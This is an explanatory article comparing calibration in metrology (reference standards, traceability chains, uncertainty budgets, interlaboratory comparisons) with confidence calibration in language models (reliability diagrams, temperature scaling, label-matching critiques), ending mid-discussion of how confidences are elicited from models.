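# Metrological calibration and confidence calibration in language models

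## Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" refers to two different checks. In metrology, the science of measurement, it means comparing an instrument with a reference of known value and using the comparison to correct the instrument's readings. In machine learning, it means agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Both checks compare a number with something more trustworthy, so they are easy to confuse. An AI model described as "well calibrated" usually has no certificate like the one that comes with a laboratory balance, though a reader may assume it does.

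Calibrating a thermometer is an example of the metrological sense. A laboratory places the thermometer in a water bath that a calibrated reference thermometer has measured at 37.00 °C, and the thermometer shows 37.4 °C. Its user then subtracts 0.4 °C from readings near that point, so a reading of 37.9 °C becomes a result of 37.5 °C. The laboratory also states how far off the corrected result may still be, say 0.1 °C either way, because the bath drifts a little, the reference thermometer is not perfect and the display has only one decimal.

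Suppose a language model, a program that generates text, answers a long list of questions and gives each answer a probability of being right. If 80 of the 100 answers it marked 80% match the answer key, the model is well calibrated at that level of confidence. If only 60 match, it is overconfident, and a user would do well to read its "80%" as closer to 60%. The count is also uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 80% would score anywhere from about 72 to 88 in most samples of 100. Checking calibration this way does not correct the wrong answers.

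### Calibration in metrology

Metrologists take their terms from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), produced by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Entry 2.39 of the third edition defines calibration as a two-step operation carried out under specified conditions. In the first step, the laboratory relates the values supplied by its reference standards to the corresponding indications, which are the instrument's uncorrected readings. Both the values and the indications have uncertainties. In the second step, the laboratory uses this information to establish a rule for converting later indications into measurement results. In the bath example, the first step pairs the reference value 37.00 with the indication 37.4, and the second produces the instruction to subtract 0.4 and allow 0.1 either way.

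The phrase "under specified conditions" matters because one comparison at 37 °C gives very little information about readings at 5 °C or 90 °C. Laboratories therefore normally compare at several points. The outcome may be a table, a curve, a diagram or a plain statement, according to the notes in the full text published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). A fixed correction, such as the −0.4 °C above, is the simplest case.

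In another of those notes, the committee remarks that people often mistake the first step for the whole of calibration. The habit has some basis in an older definition, which had a single relation between an indication and a result, established by reference to standards. Luca Mari, a member of the group that revises the VIM, compares the two definitions in slides on the website of IMEKO, the International Measurement Confederation. JCGM (2023), a draft of the next edition, explains that both steps are necessary because without the second, nobody can put an uncertainty on the results that the instrument later produces. A thermocouple, for example, indicates a voltage, and only the second step turns that voltage into a temperature.

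The committee also warns against confusing calibration with adjustment and verification. Adjustment changes the instrument, as when a technician turns a screw until the thermometer shows 37.0 °C in the bath. According to the 2023 draft, the instrument must usually be calibrated again afterwards. Many devices have a "self-calibration" function, which the committee says should be called adjustment. Verification supplies evidence that an item meets a stated requirement. The thermometer in the example passes if a clinic tolerates errors of up to 0.5 °C, but fails if the limit is 0.2 °C. Calibration alone does not show whether an instrument meets a requirement. These terms are hard to keep separate in practice, and Quality Magazine, a trade publication, urges everyone involved in calibrating an instrument to make sure they are talking about the same process.

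The reference thermometer was itself calibrated earlier against a better standard. When every calibration in the chain back to an agreed reference is documented, metrologists call this metrological traceability.

### Calibration of stated confidence

The definition in common use in machine learning comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who studied classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the correct answer and P̂ for the confidence attached to Ŷ. The model is perfectly calibrated if

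P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A language model is calibrated if, among all the cases in which its confidence is p, the share of right answers is also p. Thompson and Desai (2026) use the same notion in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*. They work at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the United Kingdom's national metrology institute, where "calibration" is used daily in its metrological sense. A European metrology programme provided part of their funding.

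Guo and colleagues point out that no real model is perfectly calibrated, and that nobody could confirm perfect calibration from a finite number of answers, since confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and hardly any two answers share exactly the same one. Evaluators therefore usually use a reliability diagram. They sort answers into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins each a tenth wide, and plot the share of right answers in each bin against confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal, and where a model is overconfident they fall below it. In the comparison that opens the 2017 paper, a five-layer network stayed close to the diagonal on a set of images in 100 categories. A 110-layer network classified more of the images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so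 a reader cannot tell a bin of six answers from one of six thousand. Researchers therefore also condense the gaps between confidence and accuracy into a single error figure. They have many ways of doing so, and Lane (2025) counted 82 major metrics in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

This kind of check does not require a list of classes for language models, as long as someone can judge whether each answer is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) prompted 15 leading models to state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its actual chance of being right.

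*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. Its average stated probability was 0.617, but its observed success rate was 0.103. The design probably widens the gap somewhat, because a model choosing its own problems will pick a disproportionate number whose difficulty it has underestimated. The result therefore does not carry over directly to questions chosen by someone else, but the model was still badly miscalibrated on this task.

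This use of the word comes mainly from the study of forecasts, not of instruments. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) credits the idea of matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies to a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, and one of the standard scores to Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Weather forecasts are easy to check this way, because a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days soon has a record of how many were wet. Brier called his subject the "verification" of forecasts, a word that metrologists use in a different sense. Psychologists then made the same comparison with human judgement, asking people how sure they were and checking how often they were right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on this research, citing a handbook chapter by Don Moore, Elizabeth Tenney and Uriel Haran on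 overprecision, people's excessive certainty that their judgements are accurate.

### What each check compares and corrects

| | Metrological calibration | Confidence calibration |
|---|---|---|
| What the check compares | An instrument's indications | The probabilities a model attaches to its answers |
| With what | Values of a reference standard, with stated uncertainty | The observed share of right answers |
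| What correction follows | A rule that turns later indications into results | A rule that rescales later probabilities; the answers stay as they were |
| What document results | A calibration certificate | No set form; often a reliability diagram or an error figure in a paper |

Mark Levene, a principal scientist at NPL, is one of the few people who have compared the two checks in print. In *Calibration in machine learning*, a post for the AI Standards Hub, he explains both kinds of calibration and concludes that both have to deal with uncertainty. A metrologist takes repeated readings and compares them with a measurement standard. In machine learning, the evaluator compares the model's predicted probability with the frequency observed in a validation set, a collection of cases set aside for checking. Levene writes that this observed frequency acts as the reference probability.

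The parallel is fair, but his example oversimplifies it. For simplicity, he takes the reference frequency of rain from repeated runs of a weather simulation, so if seven runs in ten end in rain, the reference is 70%. But a simulation can be wrong about the weather. Forecasters who check their own record count the days on which it actually rained, and Guo and colleagues likewise count answers that match a true label. Unlike a laboratory's reference standard, even this frequency exists only for the cases used to compute it, and it is only as good as the method used to judge which answers were right.

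The word "calibrated" also means different things in the two fields. On Levene's account, a device is calibrated once someone has made the comparison and issued a certificate with the expected values, the measured values and the uncertainty. The thermometer that reads 0.4 °C too high is therefore calibrated, and perfectly usable. In machine learning, a model is calibrated to the extent that its confidence matches its accuracy, so an overconfident model is miscalibrated even if a reliability diagram documents the error meticulously.

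The most important difference is in what the correction changes. Subtracting 0.4 °C from a thermometer's reading changes the value the user wanted, while correcting a model's confidence changes a number that accompanies the answer. The most common method for models is temperature scaling. A classifier gives each candidate answer a raw score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before the softmax is applied. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, the leading candidate gets a probability of 84%. If T is 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and that probability drops to 63%, but the candidate still leads. Engineers choose T using held-out examples and leave the network's own parameters fixed.

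*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that temperature scaling preserves the order of the candidates, and therefore accuracy, which some other calibration methods do not guarantee. If a model incorrectly names Sydney as the capital of Australia with 90% confidence, a good correction might lower its confidence to 55%, but its answer would still be Sydney.

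The lower figure is still useful because it can change what people do with the answer. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. *MOMO* (2021), which describes software for sorting medical scans that a hospital receives from outside, uses temperature scaling so that the system can handle confident and uncertain classifications differently. In both examples, calibration improves the decision about when to rely on the model without changing what the model knows.

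The nearest thing in metrology to a model's stated confidence may therefore be the uncertainty on the certificate, rather than the reading. A laboratory that reports 37.5 °C ± 0.1 °C at 95% probability has also attached a probability to a claim. If one could learn the true temperature in many such cases, one could count how often it fell inside the interval. Levene describes a similar check for models that predict a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, which tests whether the temperature stays at or below a given value as often as the model's probability implies. The parallel is limited, however, because the VIM bases the probability of such an interval on the information available to the laboratory, not on a count of past successes.

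### Two senses of "standard"

The word "standard" causes almost as much trouble. In JCGM's entry 5.1, *measurement standard*, the committee notes that English uses "standard" for at least two things that French names separately. An *étalon* is a reference standard, which realises the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and uncertainty, and serves as the basis of comparison. The committee's examples include a one-kilogram mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms and a solution with a pH of 7.072 and an uncertainty of 0.006. A *norme* is a documentary standard, a published specification or set of requirements. Geoanalysts, who measure the composition of rocks, have the same difficulty. Their association, the IAG, gives "standard" in its terminology guide as the classic example of one term with two completely different meanings.

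ISO/IEC 17025, which sets requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, is a documentary standard. A laboratory can comply with it but cannot compare a thermometer with it to find a correction. Documentary standards often prescribe how to use reference standards, and many borrow the VIM's terms. According to figures that ISO presented at JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), 454 standards refer to the vocabulary. But an AI developer may satisfy a documentary standard for managing risk or documenting a model even though no reference standard exists for the model's answers. The AI Standards Hub, where Levene's post appeared, takes its name from the documentary sense, while the "measurement standard" in the post is an *étalon*.

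The vocabulary is being revised in a way that matters for AI. In the third edition, measurement does not apply to nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. An image's class is a nominal property, and so, arguably, is whether an answer is correct. Read strictly, the edition's definition of calibration (entry 2.39) therefore does not apply to a classifier's output. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which was open for voting from 21 April to 14 July 2026, moves calibration to entry 5.18 and adds a chapter on nominal properties, with entries for an "examination standard" and "examination calibration". Most of the new terms come from clinical laboratories, where establishing a patient's blood group is a routine examination.

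The committee's working group on measurement uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025 with experts from national metrology institutes. One of its main conclusions was that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology. The draft's list of entries does not include confidence calibration.

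## The view that calibration needs a documented chain to a reference standard

A laboratory can state the uncertainty of its reference standard only if someone has compared that standard with a better one or has realised the unit directly, by building a system that satisfies the unit's definition as closely as possible. Under entry 2.41 of JCGM's VIM, a measurement result is metrologically traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, "each contributing to the measurement uncertainty".

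Anyone who thinks all calibration should follow this model will object to much of what machine-learning researchers call calibration. A reliability diagram does not show the uncertainty of the answer key or link the key to a better reference.

### One temperature reading and its chain

Suppose a clinic must keep vaccines between 2 °C and 8 °C, and its refrigerator thermometer shows 5.3 °C. A few months ago, an accredited laboratory calibrated this thermometer by comparing it with the laboratory's own reference, a platinum resistance thermometer. The clinic's thermometer read 0.2 °C too high near 5 °C, so the corrected temperature is 5.1 °C.

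A national metrology institute calibrated the laboratory's platinum thermometer in much the same way. The institute ties its own thermometers to the kelvin, the unit of temperature. For everyday work it does this with reproducible states of matter, such as the triple point of water (0.01 °C, the only temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour coexist), and an agreed scale for the temperatures between them.

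The chain ends at the definition of the unit. Since 2019 the kelvin has been defined by a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. The Particle Data Group's *Physical Constants* (2026) lists this constant among those that now have defined values. A defined value has no uncertainty, so there is no higher standard to compare it with. How scientists arrived at a first temperature scale without an earlier one is a separate problem.

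Each step adds uncertainty. The figures below are standard uncertainties, meaning uncertainties expressed as standard deviations. They are invented but plausible for a modest thermometer.

| Step | Standard uncertainty added | Combined so far | Who vouches for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The national institute calibrates the laboratory's reference | 0.01 K | 0.010 K | Other national institutes, through comparisons |
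| The accredited laboratory calibrates the clinic's thermometer | 0.03 K | 0.032 K | An accreditation body, under ISO/IEC 17025 |
| The clinic takes a reading | 0.12 K | 0.124 K | The clinic |

The combined figures come from adding squares:

u = √(0.01² + 0.03² + 0.12²) = √0.0154 ≈ 0.124 K.

Doubling this gives an expanded uncertainty of about 0.25 K, which covers roughly 95% of cases if the errors follow a normal distribution. The clinic can therefore report 5.1 °C ± 0.25 °C. Adding squares is right when the three errors are independent, because independent errors partly cancel. If they had a common cause and pushed in the same direction, they would add up to 0.16 K before doubling.

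The largest contribution dominates the total uncertainty, and the top of the chain is often the least important part for the person reading the display. If the national institute halved its uncertainty, the total would still round to 0.124 K. Replacing the refrigerator's thermometer, which contributes 0.12 K, with one that contributes 0.06 K would reduce the total to 0.068 K.

The clinic also has to keep records. *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) sets out the policy of NIST, the United States' national metrology institute. It lists what every link in the chain requires: a clearly defined property, a full description of the measuring system, a value with a documented uncertainty, and a specification of the reference at the time of the comparison. Each link also needs a programme of regular checks on the instrument and the reference, because either may drift.

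In their checklist, much of this work falls to the customer. Before sending an instrument away, the customer repeatedly measures something stable with it and charts the results. When the instrument comes back, the customer repeats those measurements with the old values to find out whether the journey or the handling has changed it, and then adopts the new calibration. The customer also runs the same checks just before and just after any measurement meant to be traceable.

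### Who vouches for each link

ISO/IEC 17025 covers the middle of the chain. An accreditation body, such as the programme NIST operates, sends assessors to examine a laboratory's equipment, staff, procedures and uncertainty calculations. If they are satisfied, the body declares the laboratory competent for a named list of tests or calibrations. Possolo and colleagues stress that this finding is about the laboratory's capability and does not extend to any particular result. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and sign arrangements to promote acceptance of each other's laboratories, so that a manufacturer does not need a new audit in every country it sells to.

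National institutes have no higher laboratory to inspect them, so they check one another. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up a Mutual Recognition Arrangement in 1999, in which the institutes' directors agreed to compare their standards regularly and recognise one another's certificates. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps a database of the comparison results and of each institute's stated measurement capabilities and uncertainties. NIST accepts other signatories' certificates as valid, but a result traceable to another country's standards does not thereby become traceable to NIST's.

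Under a policy in force since 31 May 2019, NIST certifies the traceability only of results that it provides itself, directly or through an official programme. A result described as "NIST-traceable" is therefore not necessarily one that NIST has certified. One official programme, for gas mixtures, began in 1992 as a partnership with the Environmental Protection Agency and gas companies. For all other results, the provider must support the claim of traceability and the user must judge it. NIST explains that most of the steps involved happen on the customer's premises, where it has no control.

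A NIST calibration report gives one or more values with their uncertainties, and confirms that NIST carried out the procedures needed for validity and traceability. It applies only to the specimen tested, at the time of the test. A manufacturer may truthfully say that NIST calibrated its primary standards, but may not use the report to suggest that NIST endorses the product or guarantees its later performance. The report's number is not sufficient proof of traceability, although people often use it that way. Traceability is a property of results, not of instruments, laboratories or companies.

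Certificates also change. NIST issued one for a cast-iron reference material in 1999 and reissued it in 2019 after re-evaluating the uncertainties, so a user with the old copy would have outdated figures.

Even a documented chain does not make a result good enough for its purpose. In a note to its definition of traceability, JCGM warns that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is adequate or that no mistakes were made. The clinic's thermometer is traceable, but a result of 7.9 °C ± 0.25 °C would not show that the vaccines had stayed below 8 °C.

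### Counts and identities

Accuracy on a set of questions is a count of correct answers, so Possolo and colleagues' account of counts applies directly to it. Their example is a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells in a patient's sample. They regard the traceability of the number 63 to the unit 1 as trivial. The result depends on a standard outside the International System of Units (SI) for what a neutrophil is, perhaps a varied collection of images with a description of identifying features. The result also needs an uncertainty, and with a simple statistical model for counts, the technician might report 63 give or take 8.

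They do not discuss AI, but their reasoning closely fits a confidence-calibration study. An evaluator who reports that 80 of 100 answers were right has also counted members of a category, and the count depends on a standard for what makes an answer right. Evaluators often report sampling uncertainty, which is easy to work out, but the uncertainty in deciding which answers count as right is harder to state.

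NIST's position on categories is also broader than that of the VIM's third edition. Possolo and colleagues accept that a property such as the identity of a DNA base can be measured, and that the result can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, though not to the SI. They suggest expressing the uncertainty as a set of probabilities: adenine 93%, guanine 4%, cytosine 2%, thymine 1%. A classifier's output has the same form, but a traceable identification involves comparison with an accepted standard for adenine, such as its mass spectrum in a NIST database.

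NIST sometimes also states confidence in words. When its staff identified the plant in a *Ginkgo biloba* reference material by sequencing its DNA, they used a scale running from "Ambiguous" through "Confident" and "Very Confident" to "Most Confident". NIST certifies an identity only at the top level. So a metrology institute can certify a category with a stated confidence when there is an agreed reference for it.

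### Matching labels and measuring a defined quantity

The philosophical case for the metrological view comes from Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement at McGill University. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), Tal distinguishes two ideas of accuracy. In supervised machine learning, which trains models on labeled examples, researchers usually call a model accurate to the extent that its predictions match the labels in a reliable and representative dataset. Tal calls this the label-matching conception. In metrology, accuracy is closeness to the value of the quantity as defined. No one can know that value exactly, so every estimate of accuracy is itself uncertain.

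His main example is the atomic clock. The SI second is the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom. The definition refers to an unperturbed atom, free of gravitational and magnetic fields, thermal radiation and contact with other atoms. No laboratory can provide such an atom. More than a dozen of the world's best clocks approximate it in slightly different ways, so they tick at slightly different rates.

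Metrologists solve this by modelling each clock in detail, measuring its surroundings, and estimating how far its frequency departs from the ideal, rather than by declaring one of the clocks correct. For instance, they vary the density of the caesium atoms and use theory and statistics to predict what the frequency would be at zero density. The uncertainty of that prediction becomes part of the clock's uncertainty.

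When metrologists calibrate a clock against a more accurate reference clock, they include the reference clock's own estimated errors in the calculation. If they only adjusted the clock to match the reference, it would reproduce the reference's errors. Accounting for those errors lets clocks calibrated in different laboratories give consistent times even though their reference standards disagree.

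Tal's medical example shows what can go wrong when labels are treated as the final authority. In the 1990s Rich Caruana worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit, using recorded deaths as labels. A neural network predicted deaths well, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a second, more readable model trained on the same data learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

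The records were correct. Patients with asthma died less often because doctors knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent home the patients whom this care had been protecting.

The doctors wanted to know how likely a patient was to die if everyone received the same care, but the labels recorded what happened under unequal care. Tal calls this kind of gap target specification bias. The deaths had been counted correctly, and more records from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem, because they would have reflected the same unequal care. Tal distinguishes this bias from ordinary recording errors and from faults in the diagnostic tests behind the labels, both of which a more careful dataset can reduce.

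He considers the objection that machine learning was never meant to predict such hypothetical outcomes, and that a model which fits reliable data should count as accurate for the population the data came from. He answers that even ideal labels are only stand-ins for the quantity decision makers care about, so someone still has to justify the step from the labels to that quantity. He allows that matching labels is useful for checking a model internally, and may be enough for low-stakes uses such as shopping recommendations.

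Tal writes about supervised learning in healthcare, not language models, but his argument can be extended to their stated confidence. Suppose, using his example, that a model gives each of 100 pneumonia patients with asthma a 5% risk of dying, and 5 of them die after intensive care. The model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on this group. But if 20 would have died with ordinary care, a doctor who reads the 5% as a reason to send such patients home will underestimate the risk by a factor of four. Temperature scaling cannot correct this error, because the model's confidence already matches the observed frequency.

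For language models, how much this matters depends on the question. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the label is practically the same as what the user wants to know. If someone asks whether a contract clause is enforceable, the answer key may record what an annotator decided, whereas the user wants to know what a court would decide. A model whose answers match that key 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence is calibrated to the annotator's decisions. Extending that result to court decisions requires a further argument, which has its own uncertainty. Errors in the key add more uncertainty, even when the key is meant to record what the user wants to know.

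That step is the difficulty with taking metrology as the model. Clock builders can estimate how far their caesium atoms are from the ideal because they have a detailed physical theory of what disturbs them. Tal acknowledges that this kind of accuracy depends on extensive knowledge of the domain, and that methods for reporting it in machine learning are in their infancy. For a benchmark covering fifty subjects, an evaluator would need such knowledge of each one, and for some subjects it may not exist. The demand is reasonable for a hospital tool with one well-defined purpose, but much harder to meet for a general chatbot.

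### Overconfident measurements

Traceability is supposed to make stated uncertainties trustworthy. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked whether stated uncertainties in physics had been trustworthy. They compared older published values of fundamental constants and particle properties, each with its stated uncertainty, with much more precise later values. This is close to a confidence-calibration check, with physicists in place of the model and later measurements in place of the answer key.

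The physicists were overconfident. According to a summary by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a 98% interval, where only 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, 7% to 57% fell outside, with a median of 14%.

Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002 reprint) gives the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 oil-drop experiment, which measured the charge of the electron. Fifteen years later, his result proved to be off by 0.6%, three times the standard deviation he had given, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. This is a failure at a link in the chain. In a note to its definition of traceability, JCGM says that every input to a measurement should itself be traceable, with effort in proportion to its influence on the result. The viscosity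 of air had a large influence on Millikan's result.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) looked at nuclear and particle data, counting only cases in which the newer measurement was much more precise than the older one. He also left out deviations of more than ten standard deviations, to exclude most blunders. Large deviations were still far more common than a normal distribution predicts. For the lifetime of the neutron, he found that errors shrank over the years, but not relative to the stated uncertainty.

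These results do not discredit ordinary calibration certificates, because fundamental constants sit at or near the top of the chain, where researchers push equipment to its limits and have no better standard to catch a mistake. Selective publication might also explain part of the pattern, as readers of Hanson's post suggested, if unusual results are more likely to be published. Hanson replied that nearly everything in this kind of physics is published.

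A larger study removes that doubt. For *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity, dividing their difference by their combined uncertainty. Some of the data came from exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results, so neither selective publication nor a wish to agree with earlier work can have shaped those results. A subset of 3,712 measurements came from key comparisons, in which national laboratories measure important standards.

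If all uncertainties were right and errors followed a normal distribution, about 5% of pairs would differ by more than two standard uncertainties. In the key comparisons, 23% did, and more than 6% differed by over five, which should almost never happen. Across all the interlaboratory exercises, which include commercial and university laboratories, 35% of pairs differed by more than two. The national institutes did better than the average laboratory, but their stated uncertainties were still often too small. Some of the excess may have arisen because the object sent between laboratories changed on the way and the stated uncertainties did not allow for that.

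Bailey's explanation is that researchers find the errors they look for. They change the equipment, the time of day or the method and see whether the result changes, but a small unknown effect stays hidden if it is no bigger than the uncertainty they already expect. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider at CERN, nobody considered the local railway as a source of error. Better monitoring then revealed variations in the accelerator's magnetic field, and a long investigation traced them to electric current leaking from the railway lines through the machine's vacuum pipe.

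Documentation alone could not have revealed this, because a chain of calibrations records only the influences that somebody has thought of. Metrologists evaluate some uncertainties statistically, from repeated readings, and others by judgement, from experience, specifications or theory. A laboratory can be overconfident in these judgements in the same way as a language model. To correct for overconfidence, Shlyakhter proposed widening stated uncertainties by a safety factor based on the record of past errors, a method that resembles temperature scaling.

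### How laboratories check one another's uncertainties

A laboratory can misjudge its own measurement uncertainty, and metrologists check for this mainly through interlaboratory comparisons. An organiser sends the same object, called a transfer standard, to each laboratory in turn, and each laboratory measures it and reports a value with an uncertainty. *Evaluating Inter-laboratory Comparison Data* (Frahm and Wright, 2022) describes the main purpose of these comparisons as finding out whether the participants meet their uncertainty claims.

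The usual score is the normalised error, E_n. When the reference value comes from outside the laboratory, it is

E_n = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²),

where x_lab and x_ref are the laboratory's value and the reference value, and U_lab and U_ref are their expanded uncertainties, at about 95% coverage. A result passes if E_n lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose that the reference value for a thermometer's error is 0.20 K with an expanded uncertainty of 0.02 K, and that a laboratory reports 0.25 K with an expanded uncertainty of 0.06 K. The difference is 0.05 K and the combined uncertainty is √(0.06² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.063 K, so E_n, their ratio, is about 0.8 and the laboratory passes. If it had reported the same value with an uncertainty of 0.03 K, the combined uncertainty would be 0.036 K and E_n about 1.4, so it would fail. The reported value is equally far from the reference value in both cases,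 so the laboratory fails in the second only because it understated its uncertainty.

This makes E_n the closest thing in metrology to a test of confidence calibration. If a laboratory's uncertainties are right, about one result in twenty should fall outside the limits over a long series of comparisons, just as about one in five of a calibrated model's answers at 80% confidence should be wrong. An overconfident laboratory or model will fail more often than this.

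Underconfidence is harder to detect. A laboratory that claimed an uncertainty of 0.5 K in the example would score 0.1 and pass easily, although so wide an uncertainty would be of little use to its customers. Only a long run of results with suspiciously few failures would reveal the problem. A reliability diagram, by contrast, shows underconfidence as readily as overconfidence, because underconfident predictions appear as points above the diagonal.

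Frahm and Wright describe a related weakness. The uncertainty in the denominator normally includes the instability of the transfer standard and the scatter of the laboratory's own readings, so an unstable standard or scattered readings make a pass more likely. In a key comparison of liquid-flow measurements, all the laboratories passed with a turbine meter that was sensitive to swirl in the water. The meter's uncertainty was up to twelve times that of the laboratories' own references, so it could hardly have exposed a false claim. The organisers had also sent round a better meter.

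In another case, doubling the scatter in one laboratory's readings on paper improved its E_n from 1.03 to 0.79. Temperature measurement is also affected. In one comparison of platinum thermometers, the uncertainty from the comparison itself was about twice that of some participants' own calibrations.

They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for any result where the comparison's uncertainty is more than twice the laboratory's own. They prefer a criterion based on how far the probability distributions of the laboratory's value and the reference value overlap. In some of their examples, this criterion reverses a pass or keeps a result that the simpler rule would have discarded.

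Comparisons like these are routine well below the level of national institutes. In a 2026 round run by INTA, Spain's aerospace research institute, a portable calibrator worth about €10,000 serves as the travelling standard. The tests include simulated thermocouple signals at −100 °C, 0 °C and 1300 °C, and the organisers score participants by E_n. The current edition of ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022), the documentary standard for such scoring, also covers nominal properties, so organisers can run a round in which participants sort items into known categories by inspection.

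At the top of the chain, the reference value is often an average of the participants' own results, weighted by their uncertainties. Agreement is then the best evidence available, but it is not proof. *Measurement in Science*, Tal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that measurements can agree because they share a bias. Comparing instruments that work on different principles guards against this. For example, a mercury thermometer, which relies on mercury expanding evenly, can be checked against a gas thermometer, which does not. The same caution applies to using several language models to confirm one another's answers, since models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes.

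The E_n formula could also be adapted to a model's confidence, though this is not an established practice. The overconfident model from the start marked 100 answers at 80% and got 60 right, a difference of 0.20. The expanded sampling uncertainty for 100 answers at a true rate of 80% is 0.08. If the evaluator judges that the answer key could shift the share of right answers by 0.05 either way, the combined uncertainty is √(0.08² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.094. The score then has a magnitude of about 2.1, so the model clearly fails.

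If 70 answers were right instead of 60, the score would be 1.25 with the key treated as perfect and about 1.06 with an allowance for its errors, so the allowance nearly changes the verdict. On the metrological view, an evaluator who leaves out the allowance is in effect claiming that it is zero, and would have to justify that claim.

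## The view that confidence matching observed accuracy is enough

People who have to decide whether to act on an answer may find most of this machinery irrelevant. Suppose a support engineer asks a language model which of several settings is causing a fault. Changing the right setting saves an hour, and changing the wrong one wastes three. At a 75% chance of being right, the expected gain and loss balance (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3), so the engineer should act only on answers that are right more often than that. The engineer therefore needs to know how often answers of this kind turn out to be right. Checking a few hundred earlier answers and calculating the share that were right at each level of confidence is enough to estimate this, without any chain of laboratories.

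Machine-learning researchers mostly follow this view in practice and seldom argue for it. A good argument for it is that a count of right answers reflects every source of error, including those nobody has identified. Whether a model fails because of a gap in its training data or because it misread the question, its share of right answers falls. A laboratory's stated uncertainty leaves out unidentified sources of error, as the railway current at CERN showed.

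The price is sampling error, which shrinks slowly. Halving the margin of about 8 percentage points on a hundred answers takes four hundred.

### Forecasts and rain gauges

This view has a precedent in weather forecasting, where a forecaster's record soon shows how often it rained on days given a 70% chance of rain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use Philip Dawid's example of a forecaster to distinguish weaker and stronger forms of the requirement. In the weakest form, the average forecast over the year matches the share of rainy days. A stricter form makes the same comparison only for days when the forecast was above some threshold, such as 50%. Dawid's own form, now in common use, requires a match at every stated probability.

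In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning passes even Dawid's test, because 30% is the only forecast to check. But the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day.

The precedent also depends on metrology more than it seems. In the United States, an official chance of rain refers to at least 0.01 inch (about 0.25 mm) of precipitation, and a gauge is needed to tell whether that much fell. Somebody has to calibrate the gauge, for instance by pouring in a known volume of water, and a gauge in a windy spot catches less than falls. If the gauge missed one wet day in ten, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 70% days would be recorded as wet only 63% of the time. A statistician who lowered the forecasts to match that record would be building the gauge's error into them.

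A defender of the view can accept this. The gauge only has to be right much more often than the forecaster is wrong, and telling wet days from dry ones is not difficult. For a language model, the answer key or the grader replaces the gauge, and whether it is as dependable is a separate question.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

Unlike a forecaster, who publishes a probability, a language model has to be made to produce one, and different methods can give quite different numbers for the same answer.

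One way to get a confidence from a model is to use the probabilities with which it generates text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" against "A", "C" and "D" can serve directly as a confidence. With free text the figure is harder to interpret because it applies to one wording. Probability is split between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra", for example, although they are the same answer. The figure can also mislead when a model reasons at length before answering. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, averaged the token probabilities of the final answer and found the result badly inflated, because the model usually commits to an answer while it is still reasoning, which makes the answer's tokens very probable by the time it writes them.

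A second way is to ask the model about its own answer, as Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). After the model proposed an answer, the researchers showed it the question and that answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as the confidence, which they called P(True). This avoids the problem of wording, since there are only two possible replies. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, before it had proposed one.

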